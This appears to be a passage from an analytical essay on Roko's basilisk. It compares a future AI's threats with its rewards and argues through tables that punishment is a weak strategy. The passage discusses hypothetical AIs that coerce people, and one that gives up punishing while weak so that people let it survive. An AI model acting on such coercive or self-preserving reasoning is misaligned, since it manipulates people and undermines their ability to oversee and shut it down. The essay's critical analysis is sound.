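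For the small donor, a reward works exactly as well as a threat of the same size. It also overcomes free riding, because people who gave nothing don't get it. If p is 0.2 and f is 0.1, a reward of 1000 is just enough to cover her cost. But she has reason to welcome the offer of a reward, since she can turn it down and be no worse off, whereas refusing the threat's demand leaves her facing an expected loss.

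Human builders can make f much higher by paying people themselves. Employees receive a salary while they work, so its value to them doesn't depend on whether the AI ever exists or what it would do. Courts will also enforce the rights of employees and shareholders, but they won't enforce a promise to punish people who declined to join a project.

### Whether a promised reward is easier to believe

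A reward that has to come from the AI itself has the same weakness as the punishment. By the time the AI can give the reward, it has already received the help.

One LessWrong user tried to close this gap with an argument from the AI's own interests. If people had good reason to expect a reward, they would help, which would benefit the AI. They can't have good reason to expect a reward unless the AI will give it. Therefore the AI will give it. The first two steps show that the AI would be better off if people could trust it, but not that they can. The traveller in Parfit's desert would also be better off if the driver could trust her, but he can't, so he leaves her there. The argument needs a further premise, such as that the AI follows a logical decision theory and people can predict it accurately, and it then faces the same difficulties as the acausal threat.

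A benevolent AI would still find it easier to reward a helper than to punish a refuser. Suppose it values everyone's welfare equally, and the resources needed to give a helper 1000 could have given somebody else 1100. By its own standards, it would lose only 100 by keeping its promise, whereas punishing a refuser by 1000 would lose the full 1000, plus whatever resources the punishment used. JoshuaFox's objection still applies, since such an AI may see no reason to accept even the loss of 100. A helper would then get no special reward, but she would still share in the general benefit.

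The number of people who help also affects whether promises or threats take more resources to carry out. An AI that keeps its promises has to reward everyone who helps, while one that carries out its threats has to punish everyone who refuses. If 100 people out of 1000 help, and each reward or punishment uses one unit of resources, keeping promises uses 100 units and carrying out threats uses 900. If 900 people help, the figures are reversed. Nearly everyone who hears of the thought experiment does nothing about it, so keeping promises would probably use fewer resources. An AI that expected almost everyone to obey would expect threats to use fewer.

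Both policies also require the AI to work out who deserves what. The novelist Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, considered an AI that grows out of a simpler "seed" program by repeatedly improving itself. People living now would have only a very indirect part in its existence. Stross compared blaming one of them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child. Crediting one of them with its early arrival would be almost as arbitrary, so a donor to a seed program should lower f for rewards as well as punishments.

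These considerations make f somewhat higher for a reward from a benevolent AI than for a punishment from the same AI, but the reward is still unreliable. A salary from the builders would be a more reliable payment for helping.

### Whether a benevolent AI would punish anyone

Roko's argument is strongest when the AI's motive is to save lives. At the death rate that RowanE cited, a helper who brought the AI's arrival forward by one minute would save about 104 lives. Suppose a million people know of the threat and none of them would help without it. The AI punishes everyone who refuses, and it counts each punishment as equal to one death. The threat then does more good than harm if just under 1% of the million give in. At that point the AI punishes about 104 people for each person it persuades, and a strict utilitarian who accepted these figures would approve.

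The result depends heavily on how much each helper achieves and how bad the punishment is. The table gives the share of people who must give in before the threat does more good than harm:

| Each helper brings the AI forward by | Punishment as bad as one death | Punishment as bad as ten deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One minute (about 104 lives) | 0.95% | 8.8% |
| One second (about 1.7 lives) | 37% | 85% |

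Even the favourable cases in the table leave out willing helpers whom the threat drives away. If exactly 1% of the million give in, at a minute each, the AI comes out ahead by the equivalent of about 52,000 lives. Losing some 500 willing helpers would cancel that gain. Roko himself may have been one of those lost. RationalWiki describes him as a respected and prolific contributor who was an intern at the Singularity Institute when he wrote the post. Months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to it, and he tried to leave them behind. (Yudkowsky's angry response to the post probably contributed.) Roko put the chance of the harm he feared at something like one in 500. With L at 1000, his expected loss is 2, a tenth of what he would lose by helping.

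The punishment would also fall on the wrong people. Hobbes's ruler penalises those who contribute nothing, but Roko supposed that the AI would punish a large fraction of those who were trying to reduce the risks to humanity, perhaps the least generous half, while people who ignored the risks enjoyed the new world in comfort. Such a policy would reward people for never looking into the subject, so an AI that wanted more help would be discouraging the curiosity that leads people to offer it.

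RationalWiki raises a further difficulty for versions in which the AI punishes copies of people who have died. If the AI can reconstruct a person well enough to punish her, it can presumably also reconstruct the people who died before it was built. Their deaths would then be much less of a loss, and there would be much less reason to hurry. A defender who replies that a copy is not the person who died must also accept that punishing a copy of someone who refused to help doesn't punish her. The difficulty doesn't arise if the people who refused are still alive when the AI is built.

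Being utilitarian would not be enough to make the AI carry out the threat, either. The AI would also have to choose a general policy and act on it, as under a logical decision theory. If it judged each act by its effects, it would have no reason to punish anyone, because the punishment would only add suffering.

Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI, his term for one that preserves human values, would make such threats at about zero, because he thought they were contrary to those values. His argument is persuasive for the AI he had in mind, but it doesn't fully reassure us about what well-meaning people might build, because they could mistakenly build an AI that isn't Friendly. Suppose a well-meaning project has a 5% chance of producing a crude utilitarian AI, and 2% of such AIs would adopt the policy of punishment. Then f is 0.001 for an AI from that project. Even if the project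 is certain to succeed, the threat's leverage is 1, compared with a cost of 20.

His other reply, that builders who expected this from a design would choose a different one, is stronger than it first appears. The threat works only on people who foresee the punishment. If ordinary donors can foresee it from what they know of the design, the builders can too, and since they want a benevolent AI, they will remove it. Roko's post is an example, because he noticed what he took to be a fault and asked for a change in the AI's goal. The reply fails if builders see the fault but can't correct it or are too rushed to try. It also doesn't cover builders who want the punishment, but they are not building a benevolent AI.

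Even an AI with no moral objection to threats might do better without them. In *Todays xkcd*, bogus asked why an AI that was going to spend resources on influencing people wouldn't use them to reward its creators. People would deal with an AI that did. Jiro expected a mixture of rewards and punishments to work best, but allowed that an AI might permanently give up punishment while it was still weak, because people would be more willing to let it survive if it could never hurt them. People could still inspect what such an AI had done and respond, which could make its commitment not to punish more believable than a future AI's commitment to punish.

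### A bidding war for supporters

If people would rather deal with an AI that offers rewards, perhaps competition would eliminate the punisher. A LessWrong commenter developed this idea into an argument with four imaginary AIs, each of which needs human help to be the first one built:

1. The original AI punishes anyone who doesn't give it everything.
2. A second AI, the "Judge", makes the same demand and the same threat but also rewards its supporters. People prefer it, since they get more for the same sacrifice.
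3. The "Discounter" matches the Judge's reward and punishment but asks for less. It might want a single payment of $1,000, or one cent.
4. The "Benefactor" keeps the reward and the low price and punishes nobody. Most people would like the world to contain less suffering, so they choose it, and it becomes the AI most likely to exist.

The commenter compared the third step to two equally good laundry detergents, one at $30 a kilo and the other at $20. To test the argument, suppose that each AI has a 0.1 chance of existing, that one person's help hardly changes that chance, and that fL and fW are both 100. To keep the figures comparable, suppose also that the original AI and the Judge ask for the usual 20 instead of everything a person has.

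| AI | What it asks | Punishment avoided | Reward expected | Gain from supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Judge | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Discounter | 1 | 10 | 10 | +19 |
| Benefactor | 1 | 0 | 10 | +9 |

The first two improvements work as the commenter says. The last one doesn't work on selfish people, because dropping the punishment removes a reason to comply, so they gain 10 less from supporting the Benefactor than from supporting the Discounter. This step therefore requires a small sacrifice, although the commenter held that it requires none. If a billion people would otherwise face an expected loss of 100 each, and a supporter shifts one chance in a billion from the Discounter to the Benefactor, she gives up 10 and spares others an expected 100. She should make the switch if she cares about a stranger at least a tenth as much as about herself.

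Expectations can also keep people supporting the original AI when a rival makes a better offer. Suppose the original's chance of existing rises to 0.6 and each person has time to support only one AI. Supporting the original then gains her 60 − 20, or 40. The Judge would need a chance above 0.3 to be the better choice, and the Discounter would need slightly more than 0.2. If everyone expects the original to win, nobody wants to be the first to switch, however generous its rivals are. The commenter assumed that people would support the AI with the best offer and so make it the most likely to exist. They might, but only if each person expected the others to do the same.

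The price war has a different problem, which is that an AI needs help and a very low price brings in very little. Suppose that a million people give the Discounter chances of existing spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and that each supports it if her expected benefit, 200p, exceeds what it asks:

| What the AI asks | Share who support it | Total help |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 7,500,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 10,000,000 |
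| 10 | 75% | 7,500,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 975,000 |
| 0.01 | almost everyone | about 10,000 |

An AI without rivals would do best by asking for 20. Competition could force AIs to ask for less, but the winner would have hardly any resources, and 50,000 altruists who each gave 20 to an ordinary project would raise more than the million people who were asked for 1. When the demands are very small, people also don't have to choose between AIs. Someone could give 1 to each of ten AIs and still give less than 20 in total, and none of the ten would gain an advantage over the others. If the demand is small enough, a person already meets it, so the threat gives her no reason to act differently.

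The detergent comparison fails because these AIs haven't offered anything. A shopper can read the price on a box and complain if it turns out to be empty. A person considering these AIs has to make up their offers herself, and she can always imagine one that promises a larger reward and asks for less. This leads back to Pascal's mugging, with a reward in place of a penalty. No one enforces the promises either. If the Judge has only a 0.01 chance of keeping its promise, its expected reward falls from 10 to 1, and it is hardly more attractive than the AI whose offer it was supposed to beat.

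The argument does show that punishment isn't the obvious strategy for an AI that wants help. Such an AI has alternatives that burden its supporters less and can motivate the pivotal engineer, which no threat can do. But that doesn't make the Benefactor likely, because which AI people build first will depend on their knowledge, goals and money, and hypothetical AIs can't change any of these with offers.

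Human projects do compete for staff and money, and the commenter's reasoning applies to them with fewer changes. They can pay people now, sign contracts, and publish enough of their plans for outsiders to check whether the design includes punishment. A project that announced it would build a punishing AI would have to recruit engineers who could get the same salary from a project that did not.
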